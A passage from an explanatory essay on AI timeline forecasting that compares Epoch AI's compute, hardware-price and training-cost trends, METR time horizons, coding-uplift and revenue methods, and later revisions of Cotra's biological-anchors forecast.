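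A newer series from Epoch AI counts chips in proportion to how many buyers chose them. A record covers one type of chip in one quarter and contains the number sold, the price and the peak speed. Most of these chips have no list price. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI estimates one from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI estimates what they pay manufacturers. This makes their chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. The average for a quarter is:

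**performance per dollar = total speed of all chips sold ÷ total money spent on them**

Computing speed per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² units between early 2023 and the end of 2025. A line fitted to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent, so the price of computation halves every 1.7 years. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years corresponds to growth of 32 per cent a year, just below the interval. The critics expected prices to halve every three to four years, which is further from the measured rate.

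However, the growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar improved by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Using only the first and last quarters would give a growth rate of 40 per cent a year instead of 49. Because so much of the growth came from one change of chip generation, it is a weak basis for predicting the price of computation in 2040.

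Combining this series with the compute records can also cause errors, because the two use different units. This series measures speed as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. The compute records count either as one FLOP. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and its chips run twice as fast, its recorded training compute doubles, but its chips' performance per dollar in this series stays the same. Anyone who divides the compute by the performance per dollar will wrongly conclude that the developer spent twice as much.

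### Training cost

Cost estimates cover fewer models because they require details of the training run and the price of its hardware. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates cost in three ways: the price of the hardware and energy, the cost of renting the same computing, and the total cost including staff. For hardware, the first method counts only the share of its value that the training run uses up. If a cluster of chips costs $1 billion and loses its value evenly over four years, a three-month run uses up about $63 million of that value.

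By this method, the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. These estimates depend on which costs are included. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributes 47 to 67 per cent of the development cost to hardware, 29 to 49 per cent to research staff and 2 to 6 per cent to energy. Cotra's forecast covered only the computing for the final run, so comparing it with the full development cost would make it look too low.

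The growth in spending is the least certain of the three trends. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure is 3.5 times a year, given without an interval. It is consistent with the other two trends, since 3.5 multiplied by 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the growth in training compute, but the three trends cover different periods. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses the same database, tracks the cost of the most expensive known run. That record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, which is only about 2 times a year. The record rises only when someone estimates the cost of a more expensive run, so secrecy could explain part of the gap between the two rates.

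### A forecasting tournament puts the inputs to the test

Once these datasets existed, forecasters could check within a few years whether they had been right about the trend inputs. The best example is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the superforecasters' answers that Hadshar put into Cotra's model. From June to October, 169 people, including 89 experts in related fields, answered questions about catastrophic risks. Three questions concerned the trend inputs: the lowest price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training on the ImageNet photographs.

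No tournament question was about the distribution of the compute requirement. Each question needs an answer that a judge can look up after a fixed date, and no judge could look up the requirement in 2024 or 2030.

The superforecasters' median answers led to a median date of about 2090. Hadshar also calculated a range, from about 2065 using their most optimistic answers to after 2100 using their most pessimistic. The table compares both sets of inputs with Epoch AI's estimates.

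| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | About $50 million in 2022, hundreds of millions by 2025 |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025, revised in 2022 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Doubling time of spending | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | About 7 months |

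OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament, at a cost that already exceeded the superforecasters' forecast for the largest training run of 2024. Some superforecasters had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, or that companies had been spending on compute for status. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was probably too high, and she had become less confident of it in 2022 because technology shares had fallen. Her conservative forecast of $300 million was closer.

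On hardware prices, Hadshar concluded in 2023 that both forecasts were already wrong and that Cotra's was certain to end up closer. Epoch AI's estimate lay outside the superforecasters' 90 per cent interval. But this comparison depends heavily on definitions. The tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies receive. Epoch AI's figure of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is for the best chip on the market. Dividing GPT-4's estimated compute by its estimated cost instead gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and by that measure the superforecasters' figure was not too low. This result is ten times lower than Epoch AI's, partly because the cost of a real run also includes servers, networking and idle time.

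Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar avoids some of this trouble, since the result is training compute, which Epoch AI estimates separately. The superforecasters' medians imply a largest run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, about half the 5 × 10²⁵ used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known model released by the end of that year. Cotra's original inputs from 2020, $1 billion and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, imply 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. That was close to the largest known run, Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶, though she probably overestimated its cost.

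The superforecasters did much worse on growth. Their doubling times imply that the largest training run grows by a factor of 1.3 a year after 2024. Grok 4 came out half a year into that period and used about 18 times the compute those rates imply. The slow growth is also the main reason their inputs led to a date of 2090. However, their doubling times describe the whole period to 2050, so nobody can score them fully yet, and growth by a factor of 5 a year can't last until then.

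The tournament therefore supports part of the case for separating the measurable trends from the compute requirement. Within three years, forecasters could see that the superforecasters had underestimated growth in spending, but nothing that happened in those years could show who was right about the requirement. But the inputs that could be checked also matter to the forecast. Careful forecasters with access to public data disagreed with Cotra about them by enough to move the date by forty years, at least for a reader who accepts her requirement distribution.

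The participants also showed that people can forecast the trends without believing the model. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a probability of about 35 per cent for transformative AI by 2070. When the superforecasters were asked directly, using a definition based on economic growth, their median answer was 3.75 per cent.

### Thresholds in law

Governments also use training compute thresholds in AI regulation. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law on advanced models, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold.

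An official who applies such a rule needs to know how much compute a model used and how many models are likely to exceed the threshold, but not when transformative AI will arrive. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that had done so. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates to the end of 2028 and predicts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). Regulators who expect too few models may hire too few staff or burden far more companies than they intended.

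The datasets are better suited to these forecasts than to regulatory decisions about individual models. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵. An error well within the range of a "confident" record could put either model on the other side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Such errors hardly affect a trend drawn through hundreds of models, but they could change whether a company has to follow a rule, so a regulator would need the developer's own figures.

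To choose a threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP, legislators have to judge how much compute makes a model capable enough to need extra rules, which resembles Cotra's question about the compute requirement. But a threshold does not have to be correct in the way a forecast does, because legislators can raise it if it covers too many harmless models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also considers thresholds defined relative to the largest training run. These would rise automatically as the largest run grows, but someone would still have to choose how far below it to set them.

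### Statistics, journalism and public information

The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of AI statistics, published estimates of training costs in its 2024 edition, and the cost study by Cottier and colleagues developed from those estimates. Readers of the Index may want to know whether universities can still afford to train large models, or how much American companies spend compared with Chinese ones. They can answer both questions without predicting when transformative AI will arrive. Our World in Data's readers can also use its chart to see how quickly chips have improved without making such a prediction.

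Governments use the figures too, although there is little public evidence of how. Epoch AI names the British government among those that cite its research. A citation shows that an official found a number useful, but not that it changed a decision or that the official had no opinion about transformative AI. There is even less evidence about the press. One commentator, Poleg, reuses the data and files the cost of training under finance as well as AI.

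Companies have more obvious practical reasons for using trend data. Google DeepMind commissioned the report *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of compute, power and training data. A company planning data centres needs to know how much electricity and how many chips it can get within a few years. It could commission the same projections even if it had no strong views about transformative AI.

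### Licences and money

Open licensing made much of this reuse easy. Epoch AI lets anyone copy, adapt and republish its data with credit, and offers the records as files that open in a spreadsheet, so Our World in Data and Poleg could build their own charts from them. But Cotra had also published the spreadsheet for the model, including the requirement distribution, which allowed Hadshar to run the tournament's answers through it. Open access therefore doesn't explain why people kept using the trend data more than the requirement estimates.

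Regular maintenance is a more plausible explanation. A chip series needs new prices and sales figures every quarter, and a database of models soon becomes outdated unless someone adds the latest ones. Epoch AI has employed people to do this work for years and has expanded into chip sales, company finances and data centres, tracking some of the data centres through satellite images and building permits. These sources have become more valuable as developers reveal less about their training runs. Nobody has maintained the requirement distribution in the same way, though it is hard to say what regular maintenance would have involved, since no new observations of the requirement arrive each quarter.

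Maintaining the datasets also costs money. Epoch AI sells research and advice to clients and has received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose interest in when transformative AI might arrive had prompted Cotra's forecast. At least one funder of the data had to consider that question, though most of the users described here could ignore it.

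## 2023 to 2026: how rival forecasts reused the trends

Forecasters after Cotra still needed a compute requirement, or a substitute for one, to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Some kept her anchors and added the effect of AI helping its own developers. Others estimated the requirement by extrapolating from what AI systems could already do. The simplest forecasts left compute out and extrapolated AI capabilities over time.

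### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model, the forecaster sets the rate of algorithmic progress in advance, and it doesn't depend on how capable AI has become. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a model that removed this restriction. Epoch AI followed in 2025 with a similar model, GATE. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces a later rival, both models set the compute requirement by the same method as the biological anchors. They add a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up progress toward that requirement.

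The models divide AI research, on software and hardware, into many tasks. AI can do 20 per cent of the tasks at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher level, and the forecaster has to choose the gap between the two. At each step of the simulation, the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute for running it and the compute for experiments determine how much research gets done. An equation from growth economics then turns research into better software. In its simplest form it is:

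**growth rate of S = c × R^λ / S^β**

S is software efficiency, R is the amount of research, and c, λ and β are constants. S is in the denominator because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. For illustration, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate unless research has doubled in the meantime. Companies used to offset this slowdown by hiring people and buying computers. Once AI does much of the research, R rises with effective compute, and growth can accelerate.

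The size of the gap determines how early AI starts to help with research. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every two years without AI's help. With a gap of three orders of magnitude, AI does a fifth of the research about six years before developers would otherwise reach the requirement, which is enough time for the extra research to bring that date forward considerably. With a gap of one order of magnitude, AI reaches that share only two years before. A wide gap therefore brings full automation sooner, but it also spreads the automation of research over more years.

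Both models need the same trend inputs as Cotra's because they start from today's effective compute and project its growth. With the settings Davidson chose, his model predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. GATE's median settings give 2034. Updating only the compute and algorithm figures moves Davidson's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The requirement was still a guess, and so was the gap, though a company can count how many of its research tasks AI has taken over.

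### METR's time horizon

Another group of forecasts replaced the anchors with a measurement. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This measure, called the time horizon, is unrelated to Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns training.

METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, and completed fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours. For each model, METR fitted a curve that relates success to task length. One way to write such a curve is:

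**probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon (the length at which the model succeeds half the time), and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 0.8. If h is one hour, the 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes when k is 1 and less than four minutes when k is 0.5. Two models with the same 50 per cent horizon can therefore differ a lot in how long a task they complete reliably.

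METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. The horizons in the next table come from the newsletter Understanding AI, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
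| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, but larger comparisons also suggest acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised set of tasks, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

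The faster growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been moving a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning. A company can raise that share from 1 to 50 per cent in a couple of years, but after that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget. A forecaster who accepts this explanation needs compute data to judge how long the fast trend will continue, even though the horizon measurements don't include any.

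The measurements also have faults. According to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the people who set the times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the short ones. He also pointed out that a model can get better at some tasks and receive a shorter horizon, because the improvement changes the shape of the fitted curve. Long tasks are also expensive, and each doubling of the horizon requires tasks that take people twice as long. In December 2025, Kokotajlo feared that METR would have more or less given up measuring by 2027. METR was still publishing in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

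### From a time horizon to a compute requirement

METR extrapolates by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon over calendar time. This assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace. The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, wanted a forecast that could account for a chip shortage or faster research, so its December 2025 model relates the time horizon to effective compute.

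The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and the model calculates how much more effective compute that would require. Suppose the best current AI model has an 80 per cent horizon of two hours, an Automated Coder needs one of 2,000 hours (about a year of work), and the horizon doubles with every 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The horizon must then grow by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, which requires three orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best current AI model has.

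This method has advantages over the anchors. It starts from existing models, so nobody has to guess how brains compare with chips or what the algorithms of 2020 could have done. The distance to the target is also likely to be shorter than the twelve orders of magnitude between the largest training runs of 2020 and the middle of Cotra's distribution. But the target, an Automated Coder that can replace programmers at an AI company, is narrower. The model needs more stages, and more guesses, to get from there to AI that outperforms experts in other fields.

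To turn the requirement into a date, the model combines projections of the leading company's compute and staff with an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. In most of its simulations, software contributes more of the progress than extra compute does, but the compute projections still affect the date. The group's previous model had put a closely related milestone in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The group attributed about one of those five years to slower projected growth in compute and staff, one to the need for compute to run experiments, two to a smaller contribution from AI before the milestone, and one to new estimates of other quantities, mainly the growth of the time horizon. It noted that improvements in the modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

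### Which horizon counts?

Kokotajlo was nervous about how much weight the model put on METR's trend. He wondered whether an Automated Coder would require an 80 per cent horizon of one month or of 100 years. The effect of that choice depends on the shape of the trend. If every doubling takes the same time, the growth is exponential. The AI Futures Project preferred a superexponential trend, in which each doubling is easier than the last. It argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite, and that an exponential trend never reaches infinity.

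The next table starts from an invented 80 per cent horizon of two hours. In the exponential case, every doubling takes four months. In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A year counts as 2,000 working hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
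| 1 month | 6.4 | 26 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 10.0 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 3 years | 11.6 | 46 months | 28 months |
| 100 years | 16.6 | 66 months | 33 months |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | 40 months |

Kokotajlo's two extremes lie more than three years apart on the exponential path and about one year apart on the superexponential path. But the superexponential path requires the forecaster to guess how quickly the doubling time shrinks, and existing data hardly constrain that guess. In Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast, switching from a superexponential to an exponential trend delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with the faster four-month doubling time of recent models gave 2030.

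In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its tasks and newer models kept to the fast trend. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

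On the exponential path in the table, the lower threshold saves only about six months, while the shorter doubling time saves about fifteen months over ten doublings. The growth rate therefore mattered more, as it often did in Cotra's model. However, he chose the new threshold by judging how impressive AI looks, even though the method was supposed to rely on measurement and Cotra had turned to biology partly to avoid forecasts based on such judgements.

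By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had raised a more basic doubt about whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. A model might complete almost every self-contained, year-long task that a tester could devise, and a company might still keep its engineers for work that testers can't turn into such tasks. If so, measuring more time horizons would not supply the missing threshold.

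### A calculation based on coding uplift

The August update therefore introduced another way to set the requirement. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors tracked uplift minus 1 and assumed that this quantity grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and T is the doubling time, then:

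**time remaining = T × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))**

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months from mid-August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

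Forecasters can choose a required time horizon freely, but the milestone constrains the required uplift because it compares a company that has only AI coders with one that has only human coders. In the median case, the group's full model calculates an uplift of 32 at that milestone. The group lowered this to 20 for the simple version because a company may use AI for some tasks that people could do more efficiently. The next table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

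| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Time remaining | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

The threshold now makes little difference. The large differences come from the current uplift, which somebody could in principle measure today. The table uses values that the authors considered. A METR trial found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a trial that would make them do some tasks without it. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher,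 privately estimated 1.7 for research work as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

There were good reasons to distrust the survey. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poor at estimating their own speedup. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one natural reading of the factor of 4, in which AI helps staff as much as being able to do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast without it. The article judges this very unlikely.

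A constant bias distorts the doubling time less. If staff always report twice the true value of uplift minus 1, the bias cancels when the forecaster compares two surveys. Anthropic's uplift figures rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The forecasters adjusted this to about three and a half months because the model behind the later figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo then raised his own estimate to five months, in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the first figure is a median among the thirty heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

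The full model uses estimates of current uplift and its growth rate to fit a distribution of how difficult coding tasks are. Uplift will rise quickly if many tasks are only slightly harder than those AI can already do, but people will remain useful for longer if there is a long tail of much harder tasks. The model then calculates the effective compute at which AI can do all the tasks. The forecaster doesn't enter a compute requirement directly, but the requirement still depends on a trend from a few uncertain surveys.

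### Revenue as an anchor

The same update used a third quantity, the annualised revenue of the leading AI company. Its model relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster chooses the revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder, and the model converts that revenue into a score on the index.

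Company accounts measure revenue more exactly than surveys measure coding uplift, but revenue can rise without the model becoming a better programmer. This can happen when a company moves chips from research to serving customers or raises its profit margin. The AI Futures Project therefore assumed that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

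An older version of the method extrapolates revenue and needs no capability index. The group's December 2025 post started from about $20 billion of revenue at the leading AI companies and growth of 4.1 times a year, from an Epoch AI dataset, and reached $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. At 8 times a year, the same starting point gives early 2030. The date also depends on the choice of threshold, which revenue data can't settle. A threshold of $10 trillion would bring the date forward by 1.6 years at growth of 4.1 times a year and by 1.1 years at 8 times.

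The forecasters gave coding uplift the most weight because they thought the level corresponding to an Automated Coder was clearer for uplift than for time horizon or revenue. They considered time horizon easier to measure than uplift, and a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue. Their choice reverses the assumption that trends are easier to pin down than the requirement, since they accepted a poorly measured trend to get a better-defined threshold.

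All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the authors and made them somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three versions share the rest of the model, including its projections of compute, and the same people chose the settings for each. The authors acknowledged that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, though Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation first. Their overall medians for the Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

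### Forecasts with and without compute data

These methods depend on the compute trends to very different degrees.

| Forecast | Trend data | What sets the requirement | Main guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model and GATE | Training compute and its sources, algorithmic efficiency | Biological anchors | The requirement, and the gap between partial and full automation |
| AI Futures Model with time horizons | METR's horizons, compute and staff of the leading company | A chosen time horizon | The horizon, and the shape of its growth |
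| AI Futures Model with uplift | Surveys and trials of uplift, compute and staff | The definition of an Automated Coder | Current uplift and its growth |
| METR's extrapolation by calendar | Time horizons only | A chosen time horizon | The horizon, and whether past growth continues |
| Simple uplift calculation | Surveys and trials of uplift only | A chosen uplift | Current uplift and its growth |
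| Simple revenue calculation | Company revenue only | A chosen share of the world economy | The share, and whether past growth continues |

If every new data centre were cancelled tomorrow, the last three methods would still give the same date until the effect appeared in AI models, surveys or accounts. Suppose that an Automated Coder is three orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and that compute and software each contribute half an order of magnitude a year. Every method gives three years. If compute then grows at half its former rate, a forecast that includes compute immediately changes to four years, or longer if slower experiments also hold back software. A calendar trend continues to give three years until ability visibly falls behind.

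A model gains this advantage only if somebody keeps its compute figures current. In August 2026, Halstead noted that the AI Futures Model's projections of compute and staff had not changed since the previous December, and that he now expected more investment than they assumed. The model's team also wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability seemed "increasingly fraught", and their website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. Effective compute also depends on a measure of capability, because a researcher who says that a new algorithm is worth ten times as much compute has to decide which two models are equally capable.

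### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest test of these forecasts came from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear specifications.

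The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

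METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Researchers can thus use a compute record to rule out one explanation for faster progress without knowing how much compute transformative AI requires. But METR used Anthropic's internal record, and nobody outside the company could have reached the same conclusion as confidently from public estimates.

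Outsiders can't check much of the rest either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers. Public models alone would also have left the question more open. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the unreleased models, someone could still see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth.

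Cotra, who by then worked at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. The argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps.

1. Progress in effective compute comes partly from training compute and partly from better software. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed a range of 2 to 3.
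2. Better software takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and the compute does not grow faster, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra settled on about 10 times, with a wide margin of error.

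Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's figure, which gives some support to the self-reports that Redwood Research and METR had distrusted. However, Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption in the second step that labour and compute matter equally. If labour mattered more, a smaller increase would be enough. In Kokotajlo's August calculation, uplift would have reached only about 2.5 by early November. An uplift of 10 is only one doubling, or a little over five months, from the required 20. The comparison is rough because Cotra's figure covers all research labour and Kokotajlo's covers only coding.

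### The revision of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (Adding 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure to 1 gives about the same result.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November.

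They also forecast a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Besides coding skill, an AI at this level needs research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments as well as the best people can. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. Now all the authors expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They estimated the date in several ways.

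| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations with a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

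The second and third methods contain no compute data. The last method keeps the model's projections of compute and staff, and it gives the earliest date because it lets automation speed up further progress. It is also the hardest to trust, because its date comes from simulations that the authors had considered improbable in August and that may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave later dates. They could not reach a firm conclusion about which mistake had made the original forecast too slow. They wrote the post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

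Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same report. Davidson agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but treats whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards as a separate question. The answer depends on the loop in the 2023 model, in which better AI supplies more research labour, labour and compute together produce more research, and research produces better AI. The assessment suggests that better AI adds much more research labour than Davidson had thought, since about two years' worth of ordinary progress had supplied a surprising amount.

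It is less informative about the second. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless unless compute grows too. Davidson finds a milder limit more plausible, in which a shortage of compute for experiments caps progress at several times the present pace. A doubling is too small to test that limit.

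## 2025 and 2026: where the forecast had gone wrong

By early 2026, forecasters could compare Cotra's trend inputs with five years of data. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, did so that February. He concluded that most of the forecast was sound, but that one bad estimate, of the rate of algorithmic progress, had made the predicted date about twenty years too late. He used figures that John Crox had compiled in 2025 while updating Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data.

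Alexander first considered whether Cotra's mistake was leaving out AI's help with its own development. Davidson had added this feedback in 2023, and the median moved by only ten years. Alexander also thought the feedback had barely begun to affect progress.

### The growth rates compared

| Annual growth | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
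| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives the 2.8 in the first row. The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, once for effective compute and once for training compute alone.)

Algorithms improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of 30 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. The formula t = D/g gives the effect of each correction on the time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude.

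| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's | 3.6 times | 21.6 years |
| Training compute corrected | 4.7 times | 17.9 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 years |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 years |

With both corrections, the date is 2031. Alexander wrote that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close, and the third row confirms this.

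The case against the algorithmic estimate is even stronger for the years we can check. The expected rate of 3.6 is an average over decades, but Cotra assumed that spending would rise a thousandfold by 2025 and grow more slowly afterwards. The next table compares the medium horizon hypothesis with what happened, in orders of magnitude. The outcome for training compute is the growth from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to Grok 4, and the outcome for algorithms assumes that they improve by a factor of three each year.

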